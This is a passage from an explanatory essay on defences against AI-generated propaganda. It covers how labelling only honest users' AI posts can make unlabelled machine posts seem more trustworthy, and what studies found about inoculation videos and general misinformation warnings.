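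Labels that only honest people use can make unlabelled posts seem less suspicious. Imagine 100 posts, of which people wrote 50, honest users of AI wrote 40 and a propagandist's model wrote ten. Without labels, any given post has an even chance of being machine-written. Once the honest users label theirs, 60 unlabelled posts remain, and only ten of them, or 17%, come from a machine. Readers then have good reason to be less suspicious of any unlabelled post, including the propagandist's. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with fact-checks. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable.

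### Warning readers in advance

Unlike the other controls, warning people before they see any propaganda doesn't require the propagandist, the developer or the platform to cooperate. It also works the same way whether the text comes from a hosted model, a private copy or a person.

In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos they had made to explain manipulation techniques, including emotional language and scapegoating. These overlap with the techniques that Jose and colleagues counted in machine-written propaganda. In experiments with more than 6,000 people, those who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques. The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who were asked a test question within a day did about 5 percentage points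 better than people who hadn't seen the videos.

The cheap advertisement modestly improved people's recognition of loaded language, but a person who recognises it may still agree with the post. The advertisement would also help less against a model that produces arguments in plain, factual prose.

Vaguer warnings can do harm by making people doubt true stories as well as false ones. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton, Blair and colleagues gave some participants a general warning about misleading articles on social media before showing them headlines. The warning slightly reduced belief in the false headlines, but it also reduced belief in the true ones. In 2019, OpenAI hoped that the public would learn to mistrust everything they read a little more in the months before GPT-2's full release. If people apply that mistrust equally to trolls' posts and newspaper reports, a campaign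 to spread distrust partly succeeds without having to persuade anyone.
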